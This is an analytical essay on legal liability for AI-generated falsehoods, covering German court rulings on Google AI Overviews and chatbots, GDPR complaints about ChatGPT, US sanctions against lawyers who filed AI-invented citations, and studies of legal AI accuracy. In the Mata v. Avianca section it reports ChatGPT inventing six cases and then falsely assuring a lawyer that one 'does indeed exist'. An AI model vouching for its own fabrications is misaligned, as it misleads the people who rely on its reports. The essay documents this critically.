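German law distinguishes between a direct interferer, who causes the harm, and an indirect one, who contributes to harm caused by someone else. Courts have usually treated search engines as indirect interferers, which have to act only after someone notifies them of a specific violation that is obvious at first sight. Google claimed this protection, so the case depended on whether the accusations were its own statements or other people's.

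### Why the judges attributed the accusations to Google

The judges first contrasted the overviews with ordinary search results, which show links and short extracts. The overviews answered "yes" to the search, arranged the accusations under headings and gave advice. None of the cited pages was organized that way. The judges held Google responsible for the result because it had chosen to introduce the AI and only it could influence the algorithms.

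On its own, this reasoning could make Google the author of an accurate summary of a newspaper's false story, simply because the software had reworded it. The law firm Grünecker makes a similar objection in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The firm notes that search engines have long used automated processes to rank and present information, and doubts that writing the result in ordinary sentences should automatically make it the company's own statement.

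The objection is weaker against the reason the judges gave the most weight, which was that the overviews contained claims found in none of their sources. No linked page connected the publishers to the other companies or accused them of frequently changing names. If the software added the false part, it makes little sense to say the company was passing on someone else's statement. The American *Roommates.com* decision supports this reasoning.

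*German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentions a recent study which found that AI Overviews regularly give incorrect information and include claims that their cited sources do not support. A company can find the unsupported claims by comparing an overview with the pages it cites, but that comparison will not reveal errors that come from the pages themselves. An overall accuracy rate also would not show how often the software wrongly connects a named business with fraud, which matters most to someone in the publishers' position.

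The judges' third reason was that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue. The owners of the cited pages had never accused the publishers of anything. And if Google had to remove only obvious violations, it could leave up a false accusation that took some investigation to disprove.

The gap is real, but that does not mean Google must be the author. A duty to investigate every reasonably detailed complaint would also have closed most of it, without making Google liable for errors nobody had reported.

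### Search results and search suggestions

Google relied on two rulings by Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice. In 2018, that court held that search engines do not have to check whether the pages they list are lawful, because people could not navigate the internet without search engines and a general duty to check every page might threaten the business. Search engine operators also usually have no contact with the people who wrote the pages, so they cannot easily investigate the content.

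LG München I accepted this reasoning for lists of links but not for AI Overviews. Users can find pages through the links alone, so an overview may be convenient but is not essential. Google can also check whether its software has added something by comparing the overview with the pages behind it, without contacting anyone. The judges suggested that it could use automated controls for this.

That task is much easier than checking whether everything on the internet is true, and Kalai and Vempala observe that there is no clear statistical reason for a model to add false facts when it summarizes a document. But Google would have to make the comparison for an enormous number of searches, probably with software that also makes mistakes. The judges did not examine how many errors such a check would catch or how many correct overviews it would block.

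Google told the court at the hearing that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search engines, but it offered no evidence for this. The lack of evidence about what was technically possible hurt Google's case, whereas in Georgia a similar lack had hurt Walters, who was suing the developer.

In the other ruling, from 2013, the Federal Court of Justice held that Google was responsible in principle for its autocomplete suggestions, because its own program produced them, but that it normally had to act only once it knew of a possible violation. The Munich judges considered that an AI Overview went further than autocomplete. Autocomplete might suggest a question, such as whether a company runs a scam, but the overview had given an answer.

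Google also invoked the EU's Digital Services Act, which protects companies that merely store other people's content. The judges rejected this defense because the overviews were Google's own content. They added that the act in any case allows courts to order a company to end a violation.

### Readers who take the answer at face value

Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can check an overview by following its links. The judges replied that a speaker is normally liable for a false statement even if the audience could have disproved it. Under German press law, a front-page headline that makes a complete claim can likewise be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page.

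An AI Overview likewise reads as a complete answer. The judges found nothing in these overviews to suggest they might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check them. The judges also noted that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to open all the links.

Judge Cason took a different view of ChatGPT's warnings in *Walters*, but Frederick Riehl had better reasons than most readers to doubt the answer. The Munich judges did not have to decide whether a similar warning would have protected Google, though their reasoning suggests it would not have helped much.

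The Higher Regional Court in Hamm rejected a similar argument that month. Its judgment, available on the website of the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, concerns a cosmetic clinic whose managing directors work as doctors under the names Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When someone asked the clinic's chatbot in April 2025 whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it said yes and offered an appointment. Neither man had specialist training. In further answers, the chatbot gave them two specialist titles that do not exist.

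The clinic said that customers know chatbots make mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles on its website, which were accurate. The Hamm judges replied that the clinic had not shown that customers generally know this. In their view, many customers put special trust in computer-generated answers because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. They added that a clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected its customers to distrust it.

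The last point is persuasive, but the judges cited no research on what customers believe. Public attitudes toward chatbots may also change as people encounter more errors. A defendant with good survey evidence might do better.

In an earlier case, a Hamburg court considered a post by Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On August 6, 2025, Grok's account on the social network X told a user that Campact, a German campaign group, got a large share of its funding from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any government money, directly or indirectly. The court's order, LG Hamburg (2025), prohibited the account's operator from repeating the claim, again under threat of a fine of up to €250,000.

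The Hamburg judges thought users would give Grok's statements particular weight because the chatbot described them as based on facts. They held that the operator had adopted the statements by presenting them on its account. But the order is weak authority for harder cases because it is very short, there was no oral hearing, and the operator had offered nothing to show that the claim was true.

### Why correcting the answer did not end the case

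By the time of the Munich hearing, Google could show that the original overviews no longer appeared. It said machine learning had revised the text, so there was no longer a risk of repetition or a need for an injunction.

German courts usually presume that someone who has broken the law once may do so again. Defendants normally remove this presumption by signing a declaration that they will stop and will pay a penalty for any repetition. Google had not signed one. The judges added that, even by Google's account, nobody could reliably rule out that its algorithms would produce the accusations again.

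Google's evidence that the answers varied from search to search counted against it, because this unpredictability made it harder for the company to promise that an old accusation would not return. A company therefore cannot easily argue both that its model's errors are impossible to control and that a particular error will not recur.

This point was probably not decisive, because the missing declaration would normally have been enough for an injunction. In Hamm, the clinic had switched off its chatbot as soon as it received a complaint. It then added an instruction to give neutral answers to questions containing *Facharzt*, the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that removed the word from answers. The judges accepted that the chatbot could no longer make the false claims but still granted an injunction because the clinic had not signed a declaration.

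The Munich order covers particular accusations against two companies and does not require Google to build an error-free model. An injunction may seem unfair if a company cannot guarantee that its software will comply, but Google could filter out these accusations, as Volokh proposes for reported falsehoods, or show only links when someone searches for either company. Either measure would be abstention on a very small scale and would remove few useful answers.

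Fault can become relevant again if the accusations return. German courts generally impose these fines only for a culpable breach, and the Hamm order says so explicitly. If Google installed a well-designed filter and one unusually worded version of the accusation got through a year later, Google could argue that it had done everything reasonably possible. Its case would be much weaker if it had installed no filter and merely waited for its model to improve.

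So arguing that an error was unavoidable does not prevent an injunction, but it may prevent a fine. By then, Google would have to make the much narrower argument that it could not stop a known accusation against a named company.

### When an error is easy to foresee

The Hamm judges held the clinic liable without deciding whether it had been careless, because they treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own business conduct. They also explained why the clinic would have lost under a standard based on reasonable precautions, which is useful for countries where liability depends on negligence.

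The clinic said it could not have foreseen the false answers. An outside company had built the chatbot and, the clinic said, trained it only on material such as the clinic's website texts and frequently asked questions. None of this material gave the two directors specialist titles. The clinic also argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could tell whether the error came from the wording of the question, the training data or missing safeguards.

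The judges did not need to know the exact cause. People considering cosmetic surgery want to know whether the doctors are specialists, so a careful clinic would have foreseen that they would ask the chatbot and that it might invent an answer. The clinic fixed the problem easily after the complaint, so the judges thought it could reasonably have done so before launch.

The clinic's knowledge that chatbots confabulate therefore counted against it, but only because the question was also predictable and the precaution easy to take. Specialist titles were an obvious thing for a cosmetic clinic to test, though the Hamm judges may have relied too much on hindsight, since a filter is easy to write once someone has pointed out the word to block. The clinic would be harder to blame for an invented answer about the history of its building. The judges also did not decide what would happen if a user had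 provoked the false answer with a leading question.

### German rulings in favor of search engines

A Frankfurt court, by contrast, ruled in Google's favor. In September 2025, surgeons asked it to stop Google from showing an AI Overview about penis enlargement, arguing under competition law that the dominant search engine was obstructing their business. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*, the judges dismissed the application because the overview was "ultimately not false" when read as a whole, but they thought an objectively incorrect overview could be an unlawful obstruction. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* describes such a claim as a possible route for companies harmed by false AI texts.

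Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court came much closer to contradicting it. A perfume company had objected to AI Overviews and AI Mode answers that named cheap imitations of its perfumes. LG Berlin II (2026) held that a reasonably attentive user would understand these texts as a new format for search results, not as the search engine operator's own content. The court also found that the operator did not determine what the answers said, since that depended on what other people had published.

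The Munich judges had concluded the opposite on both points. They thought the overviews presented their own answer and that Google controlled the algorithms behind it. Both courts were right about part of the process. Google chooses how the system selects sources, writes summaries and checks them, but it does not choose each sentence.

The cases also differ in ways that reduce the conflict between them. The Berlin court applied EU trademark law, under which the test is whether a company has used a brand in its own commercial communication. The perfume company did not base its case on an invented accusation, and said it was not complaining about any failure to act after notice. A court could follow Berlin on trademarks and Munich on fabricated claims about a business.

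Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach, partly because treating every AI answer as the provider's own statement might lead companies to suppress too much. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, sees the Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich rulings as evidence that German law is converging on liability. That goes too far, given the Berlin ruling and the Frankfurt applicants' loss. The Hamm judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could give lower courts clearer guidance on customer-service chatbots.

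### The limits of the Munich judgment

The publishers won only interim relief, for which they had to make their case credible but not prove it as they would at a full trial. They also lost on two of the statements they challenged. The first was that they worked with a particular debt collector. The judges did not consider this damaging enough, so the publishers had to show that it was false, and they had not done so. The second, that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, did not appear in either overview. Readers might have drawn that conclusion, but the judges would not prohibit a statement Google had not made. Google must pay 80% of the court costs.

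The most important open question is whether Google was liable before anyone complained. The judges raised the possibility that Google had to check an overview only after receiving notice, but they did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained by email and through the online form. They rejected Google's argument that it had to act only on obvious violations. After a complaint, they expected Google to compare the overview with its sources, which it had not done.

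Whether later courts require notice may matter more to developers than the question of authorship. If they do, the Munich approach will work much like Volokh's proposal. If they do not, a developer could face an injunction over an invented accusation it had never heard about.

Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on June 12 that Google planned to appeal. A copy of the judgment from the end of August in Bavaria's public case-law database lists no appeal proceedings, but this doesn't show whether Google filed an appeal. The judgment is therefore best read as one regional court's view, not settled German law.

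### When the false statement is personal data

The two publishers could not rely on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because it protects people, not companies. Someone a chatbot falsely called a criminal could try to use it. Under Article 5, personal data must be accurate, and whoever is responsible for it must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct errors without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected.

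The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested these rules in complaints about ChatGPT. In April 2024 it complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date in the model, and that its filters could not block the date without also blocking other information about the person.

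In March 2025, noyb took a more serious case to Norway's data protection authority. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, that he had murdered two of his children. The answer also correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his hometown. These details made the false story more believable and strengthened noyb's argument that it was inaccurate personal data about a real man rather than harmless fiction.

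It is unclear whether the GDPR allows for technical impossibility. The phrase "every reasonable step" gives developers some room to argue that they could not have prevented an error. Under Article 5, whether data are inaccurate also depends on the purpose they are used for. A developer could argue that a chatbot's purpose is to produce likely text, not to keep a register of facts. That argument would be more convincing for a story-writing tool than for a product that people use to look up facts about each other.

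Other parts of the GDPR favor noyb. Articles 14 and 19 excuse companies from certain duties to inform people when doing so "proves impossible", but Article 16, which requires them to correct errors, has no such exception. In a 2024 report on ChatGPT that does not bind the courts, a task force of European data protection authorities said companies cannot use technical impossibility to justify breaking the GDPR. It also said warnings about unreliable output are helpful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle.

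How hard it is for OpenAI to correct the date of birth also depends on what counts as a correction. The GDPR does not require ChatGPT to guess anyone's birthday, even though birthdays are a standard example in the proofs of unavoidable error. If OpenAI cannot make the model give the right date, it could still try to make the product decline to give one. The stronger technical objection is that such a filter would be imprecise. A regulator would therefore need evidence of how well OpenAI's filters work to decide whether the company had taken every reasonable step.

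## Lawyers sanctioned for citations that AI invented

American courts hold the signer of a filing responsible for any invented citation in it. They punish the failure to check, so a lawyer gains nothing by showing that the AI developer could not have prevented the error. The fact that such errors are well known even counts against the lawyer, because someone who knows that chatbots invent cases has more reason to check that a cited case exists.

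### The six cases in Mata v. Avianca

The first of these cases to attract wide attention in the federal courts began when Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had suspended the deadline. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine".

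Castel's sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023) describes the prompts Schwartz gave ChatGPT. Schwartz first told it to argue that the bankruptcy paused the time limit for suing, then asked for supporting case law, and later for more cases. He assumed in his requests that such cases existed, and ChatGPT produced six decisions that did not exist.

Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on March 1, 2023. LoDuca had read it for style but had not opened any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers listed seven decisions they could not find. Castel, the judge, could not find several of them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got more time by saying he was on vacation, when Schwartz was actually the one away.

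On April 25 the lawyers filed what they presented as excerpts from the decisions. One, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a suit over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The lawyers did not admit until a month later that the cases came from ChatGPT.

Schwartz said he had been unable to imagine that ChatGPT could invent cases. Castel did not believe him, because Schwartz had searched for the full *Varghese* decision and failed to find it. Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it answered that *Varghese* "does indeed exist". This did not verify the case, because the same model had invented it.

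Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a single penalty of $5,000. They also had to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Avianca had not asked for its legal fees and received nothing. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had told the truth soon after Avianca questioned the cases or after he ordered copies.

### Which sanctions require bad faith

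Castel relied mainly on Rule 11, under which a lawyer who signs a filing certifies having made a reasonable inquiry. The standard for judging the lawyer's state of mind depends on who raises the problem. If the opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer first has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. After that, the judge can punish conduct that was merely unreasonable. If the judge raises the problem, the lawyer has no grace period, and the appeals court whose rulings bind Castel requires a finding of subjective bad faith.

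Castel found bad faith in both lawyers, for different reasons. LoDuca had signed without making any inquiry. Schwartz had looked for particular cases and failed to find them, which strongly suggested that they did not exist, but he avoided confirming this. Castel wrote that "poor and sloppy research" alone would only have been unreasonable. Unlike OpenAI in *Walters*, Schwartz had reason to know that a particular output was probably false.

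Rule 11 applies in federal trial courts. Federal appeals courts have other powers, and these differ in whether they require bad faith.

| Source of power | What the court must find | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, at an opponent's request | An unreasonable filing that the lawyer did not withdraw within 21 days | Penalties, the opponent's legal fees, training |
| Rule 11, on the judge's own initiative | Subjective bad faith, according to Castel's appeals court | Penalties paid to the court, training |
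| Appellate Rule 38 | A frivolous appeal, even one that is frivolous by mistake | The opponent's legal fees and up to double costs |
| Appellate Rule 46 | Conduct unbecoming a member of the bar, or a breach of court rules | Fines, suspension, disbarment |
| Inherent authority, which courts have without any statute | Usually bad faith | Fines, fees, removal from the case and other measures |

Bush's opinion for the Sixth Circuit in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026) shows why a court might need two of these powers. The case concerned lawsuits that followed a city fireworks show in Tennessee in 2022. In three related appeals, the lawyers Van Irion and Russ Egli filed briefs with more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact.

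Bush, one of the three judges, distinguished an appeal that nobody could win from one that might have had some merit but whose lawyers made frivolous arguments. He put these appeals in the second group because some real case law might have supported them. Rule 38 covers both groups, so he did not need to find bad faith to order Irion and Egli to pay the opposing parties' reasonable legal fees in all three appeals, plus twice their costs.

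Rule 38 does not authorize fines, but Bush thought the misconduct deserved one, so he used the court's inherent authority to fine each lawyer $15,000, or $5,000 per appeal. He also referred both lawyers to the court's chief judge for possible discipline. Dinsmore & Shohl's *6th Circuit Court Of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions For Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* (2026) reports that the opponents had $26,315.09 in fees and claimed no costs, so doubling the costs added nothing. With the two fines, the total would be $56,315.09, not the six-figure sum in the article's title.

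To use its inherent authority, the court had to find that the appeals were at least partly meritless, that the lawyers knew or should have known this, and that they had an improper motive. Bush found their motive improper because they had tried to force a result that the law did not support. This is hard to reconcile with his view that real case law might have supported the appeals. His reasoning about motive could also make almost any lawyer who cited a fake case guilty of bad faith.

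The lawyers' next actions gave him better evidence. The court had ordered them to supply copies of every authority they cited, and to state who wrote the briefs, whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations. Irion and Egli refused. They argued, among other things, that the order was void because the court's clerk had signed it, and they accused the court of harassment. Both had been disciplined before for dishonesty toward a court, and Irion's discipline included a five-year suspension from the trial court where these cases began.

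The sanctions did not depend on whether the lawyers had used AI. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog points out that the judges never established this, because the lawyers did not answer.

### The signer's duty to read the cases

The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) explains why the source of a fake citation usually does not matter. Mike Sethi, an immigration lawyer in California, signed an opening brief that cited two nonexistent cases and attributed quotations to two real decisions that do not contain them. Law graduates who were not yet licensed had written the legal arguments. Sethi and his colleague William Rounds said their firm banned AI and required the graduates to check citations, but admitted that they did not normally check the citations themselves.

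The court held that Sethi broke the rules when he signed and filed the briefs, whatever tools the writers had used. A lawyer who signs a filing attests to having reviewed it, including the authorities it cites, and must read those authorities to make sure they exist and support the argument. Sethi could not pass this duty to a subordinate. The firm's ban on AI was no defense, because he would have found the fake cases if he had tried to read them.

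This reasoning makes the proofs of unavoidable error largely irrelevant to the signer, since a permanent flaw in the software is a reason to keep checking its output. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), Elrod wrote for the Fifth Circuit that the hallucination problem "has no end in sight" because it arises from how developers train and build AI, citing OpenAI's account of its own research. Kalai and colleagues limited their claim to base models, but that distinction would not have helped the lawyer in *Fletcher*.

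Pleading ignorance of the flaw is also much harder than it was in 2023. In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), the lawyer Amir Mostafavi filed an opening brief in the California Court of Appeal in which 21 of the 23 case quotations were fabricated. He said he had not known that AI could invent legal authority. The judges accepted this but still fined him $10,000. They noted that newspapers and courts had discussed the problem for several years and that California's State Bar had warned lawyers about it in November 2023.

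Mostafavi did try to check his brief. According to Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, he used ChatGPT to improve it and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok, but the fabrications remained. Running it through more models was no substitute for opening the cases, though it might have reassured a lawyer who had never heard of AI errors. Five months after *Noland*, Elrod wrote that if ignorance of the risk had ever been an excuse, it "is certainly no longer so".

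General knowledge that AI makes errors therefore matters more here than it did in *Walters*, because a lawyer can take the obvious precaution of checking each citation. If reasonable readers already distrust AI output, as Google argued in Starbuck's case, a lawyer has even less excuse for believing it.

The rule concerns whether a lawyer took care. The Ninth Circuit said it would not treat every minor typing error as a violation, and Castel noted that a legal statement is not sanctionable merely because it is wrong. For wholly invented cases, the duty can still look like strict liability, because a lawyer who reads every cited case should never file one that does not exist.

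The standard is harder to apply when the case is real but the brief misdescribes it. The Ninth Circuit thought these errors might be more dangerous in the long run, because a lawyer or judge can find them only by reading closely. Some are obvious, as when Sethi supported a point about an asylum applicant's credibility by citing a decision that did not discuss credibility. The judges acknowledged that others may look much like poor legal reasoning. A lawyer could read the case carefully and still miss such a mistake, and a court would then have to decide whether the reading was careless or simply wrong.

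Misdescriptions can still be expensive. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a ruling from the end of 2025 in Cook County, Illinois, about a brief that misrepresented 14 legal propositions. The judge ordered one lawyer to pay $10,000 and the law firm to pay $49,500 toward the opponent's legal fees.

Responsibility can also extend beyond the person who signed the filing. Rule 11 normally makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, and Castel sanctioned Schwartz for his part in a filing that LoDuca signed. In June 2026 a New York appeals court fined a lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500 over fake citations and quotations, according to Mealey's *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026). The courts did not order an AI company to contribute in any of these rulings.

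Several courts tried to spare the clients. The California judges could have dismissed Sylvia Noland's appeal, but they decided it on its merits because nothing suggested that she knew about the fabrications. For the same reason, Bush did not sanction Glenn Whiting, who had brought the appeals. Sethi's clients won on appeal, but Jacqueline Lacey's motion failed.

### How candor changes the penalty

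Heather Hersh, the lawyer in *Fletcher*, was appealing a trial judge's order that sanctioned her colleague for suing two companies without properly investigating his client's claims. Elrod and the other judges found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in the reply brief that Hersh signed. According to one of the fabricated quotations, a sanctions order needs "a specific finding of bad faith".

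When asked to explain, Hersh said that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges asked which ones, and she named six sources. One was Google Scholar, which does not provide case summaries. The judges read the summaries on three other free sites and found none of the suspect quotations. The other two sources were AI products. Hersh then admitted using AI, but said she had used it only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs.

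Elrod did not find this credible. She fined Hersh $2,500 under Rule 46 and the court's inherent authority, and wrote that she would likely have imposed a lesser sanction if Hersh had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. The court had already set aside the sanctions against Hersh's colleague, so he did not lose the appeal over the careless brief.

Sethi and Rounds had a better chance to limit the damage. Rounds found the two nonexistent cases while preparing for oral argument, before the judges or the government had mentioned them. Sethi then asked the Ninth Circuit to correct what he called "typographical errors", changing *Eduardo v. Garland* to *Udo v. Garland* and *Lay v. Holder* to *Lai v. Holder*. The new cases were real, but they were in different volumes of the law reports and did not support the arguments.

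At oral argument, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded it was possible. He and Sethi later called it probable. The judges inferred that the two men had looked for real cases with similar names to hide where the fake ones came from. They fined each man $2,500 and suspended both from practice before the court for six months. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must also state in all filings, under penalty of perjury, whether AI was used and that the citations are real.

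The judges said these penalties were severe because of the repeated lack of candor. Sethi might have received lighter penalties if he had admitted using AI and apologized when he first corrected the brief. He had to check the cases whether AI or a human had invented them, but being candid required him to say that AI had produced them.

The judges also said that, to correct a fake citation honestly, a lawyer should immediately alert the court and the opponent, describe the error and explain how it happened. Replacing the fake case with a real one is not enough. Sethi did this in another appeal, where he called two invented citations "errors" without saying that the cases did not exist. His correction therefore did not withdraw the original brief's claim that they existed.

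Courts do not consistently fine lawyers less for being candid. Kusmin Amarsingh, a lawyer suing Frontier Airlines on her own behalf, admitted that she had used AI to draft a brief that cited several nonexistent cases. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court fined her $1,000 and notified Maryland's disciplinary authorities. Hersh paid more than that for her evasions, but Mostafavi, who called his own conduct inexcusable, paid four times as much as Hersh.

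The fines differ partly because they serve different purposes. The California Court of Appeal started from the cost of processing a frivolous appeal, for which earlier fines had ranged from $6,000 to $12,500. It called $10,000 "conservative" and said it had taken Mostafavi's remorse into account. Castel asked how much would be enough to deter the sanctioned counsel and other lawyers. Candor can therefore be said to lower the penalty a given court would otherwise impose, but comparing the fines doesn't show by how much.

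A lawyer who discovers a fake citation may still be tempted to say nothing and hope nobody finds it. The risk depends partly on whether the opponent reads the cited cases.

### Opponents who miss the fakes

Avianca's lawyers searched for the cases Mata's lawyers had cited and reported the problem within two weeks. In *Whiting*, the city questioned the citations in a footnote to its brief, which prompted the court to investigate. The court then awarded the city's side its legal fees.

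Mostafavi's opponents did not notice the fabrications, and the California Court of Appeal refused to make him pay their fees. A law-library commentary from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) called this an unexpected twist, since the judges had found the appeal frivolous. The judges refused because the opponents had not alerted them to the fabrications, having apparently learned of the problem from the court's own order, and because the opponents had never filed a statement of their fees. It is therefore unclear whether lawyers who missed the fabrications but documented their fees would have been awarded them.

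Judges have since become more critical, according to ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*. In November 2025 a Minnesota court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations. The judge wrote that lawyers are obliged to do a basic check of the other side's authorities and that a court should not be "the last line of defense" against fictional cases. The lawyer escaped sanctions because he had not cited fake cases himself.

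In a California dispute over a dog, two fake cases ended up in a court order. Joan Pablo Torres Campos asked his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz, for shared custody of the dog, and her lawyer cited the cases in a letter refusing the request. Torres's own lawyer did not notice that they were fake and later cited them in a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. In March 2026 an appeals court agreed that the judge had been wrong to rely on them, but held that Torres had lost the right to complain because his lawyer had submitted the order.

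The ruling is harsh on Torres, but it does not need a new duty to check opponents' citations, because his lawyer had put the fake cases into a document of her own and so had the ordinary duty to verify them. By then, three people with legal training had handled the citations without checking them.

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a fee dispute between a lawyer and a Mississippi city, each side independently filed briefs with citations that AI had invented. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that in June 2026 the judge, Sharion Aycock, took all four lawyers off the case. Two of them came from other states, and she also banned those two from her district for two years.

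It is more doubtful whether missing an opponent's fake citations should count as misconduct. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* argues that professional rules require lawyers to look for them. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a "slippery slope". He accepts that a judge who is disappointed in their diligence may deny them relief they have asked for.

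Wilkinson's distinction is sensible. A lawyer who overlooks a fake case has not certified anything false about it, so Rule 11 is a poor basis for a sanction. A lawyer who never looked for the case also has no claim to be paid for exposing it. Refusing all fees is harder to justify, because the lawyer still had to answer a frivolous appeal, and the lawyer's client may bear the loss. A court could instead award fees for answering the appeal but not for exposing the fake case.

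### People who represent themselves

People without lawyers must also check what they file. Rule 11 covers an "unrepresented party", and Elrod cites a 2025 case in which a Mississippi court ordered a man suing Amazon without a lawyer to pay the company's costs of responding to his fabricated citations. California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026) reports a similar order against a husband and wife who had represented themselves. On August 27, 2026, a California appeals court ordered them to pay their opponents' legal fees on appeal for relying on nonexistent authorities and fabricated quotations. The trial court will set the amount, which could easily exceed the fines that Hersh and Sethi received.

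The duty makes sense for wholly invented cases. Anyone can search for a decision for free on CourtListener, Google Scholar or Justia, and someone who cannot find it there has a good reason not to cite it. People without legal training will find it much harder to tell whether a real decision supports an argument. Rule 11 requires an inquiry that is reasonable "under the circumstances", so judges can expect less of them on that point.

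Courts also have fewer suitable penalties for people who represent themselves. Judges cannot suspend a layperson from practice or refer one to a state bar, so they can mainly order the person to pay money or issue rulings that damage the person's case. When a lawyer files a fake citation, a judge can fine the lawyer and still hear the client's arguments. A person without a lawyer is both the signer and the client, so any penalty for signing the filing also falls on the client.

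## How well checking catches AI errors, and what it costs

The duty to verify rests on the assumption that checking will reveal AI errors. A lawyer who checks will nearly always catch an invented case, since looking it up takes a minute. They are less likely to catch a real case that does not support the claim in the brief, because doing so takes time, legal skill and some suspicion that the case might not fit.

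### The Stanford studies

The best-known measurements of these errors are out of date because they tested models from 2023 and 2024. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four general-purpose models on 15,000 federal cases, drawn equally from the trial courts, appeals courts and Supreme Court. The 14 tasks ranged from saying whether a case existed to stating its central holding, the legal rule it established. In more than 800,000 queries, the error rate on questions with a recorded answer ran from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

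Five of the harder tasks had no recorded answers, so the researchers asked the models each question twice and counted contradictions. At least one answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong, but the count gives only a minimum number of errors because a model can give the same wrong answer twice. The models also tended to say "yes" when asked whether a given case existed, which helps explain why ChatGPT assured Steven Schwartz that the fictitious *Varghese* decision was real.

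These models had no legal database to consult, but some commercial research tools did. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced the problem "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested those claims in *Hallucination-Free?* with 202 legal questions, which they registered in advance so that they could not pick questions to suit the results. They counted an answer as a confabulation if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it.

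Lexis+ AI confabulated on 17% of legal research questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and GPT-4, working without a database, on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI confabulated at about the same rate as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, often by declining to answer. Its direct answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

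The databases mostly changed the kind of error the tools made. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what it held. LexisNexis could therefore truthfully say that its links led to real documents, but a lawyer who relied on that assurance could still have misstated the law.

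Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and do not present their rates as typical of everyday legal research. The products have also changed. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study predates Lexis' Protégé (January 2025) and Westlaw's CoCounsel (August 2025), and advises readers to treat the study's figures "with caution in 2026".

### Newer tests of legal tools

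A more recent comparison, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), put 200 questions about US law to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT and to a group of lawyers. LLRX reports scores of 78% to 81% for the legal products, 80% for ChatGPT, which could search the web, and 69% for the lawyers. Alexi puts the lawyers' accuracy at 71%. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders are missing, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. If vendors can withhold bad results, the published scores may make the industry's products look more accurate than they are.

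The lawyers' score shows that research done without AI also contains mistakes. That does not mean lawyers can safely stop checking AI answers, since many answers from a tool that scores 80% still contain errors.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured false citations, an error closer to what gets lawyers into trouble. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the name and the volume reference belonged to different cases. The rate of false citations fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

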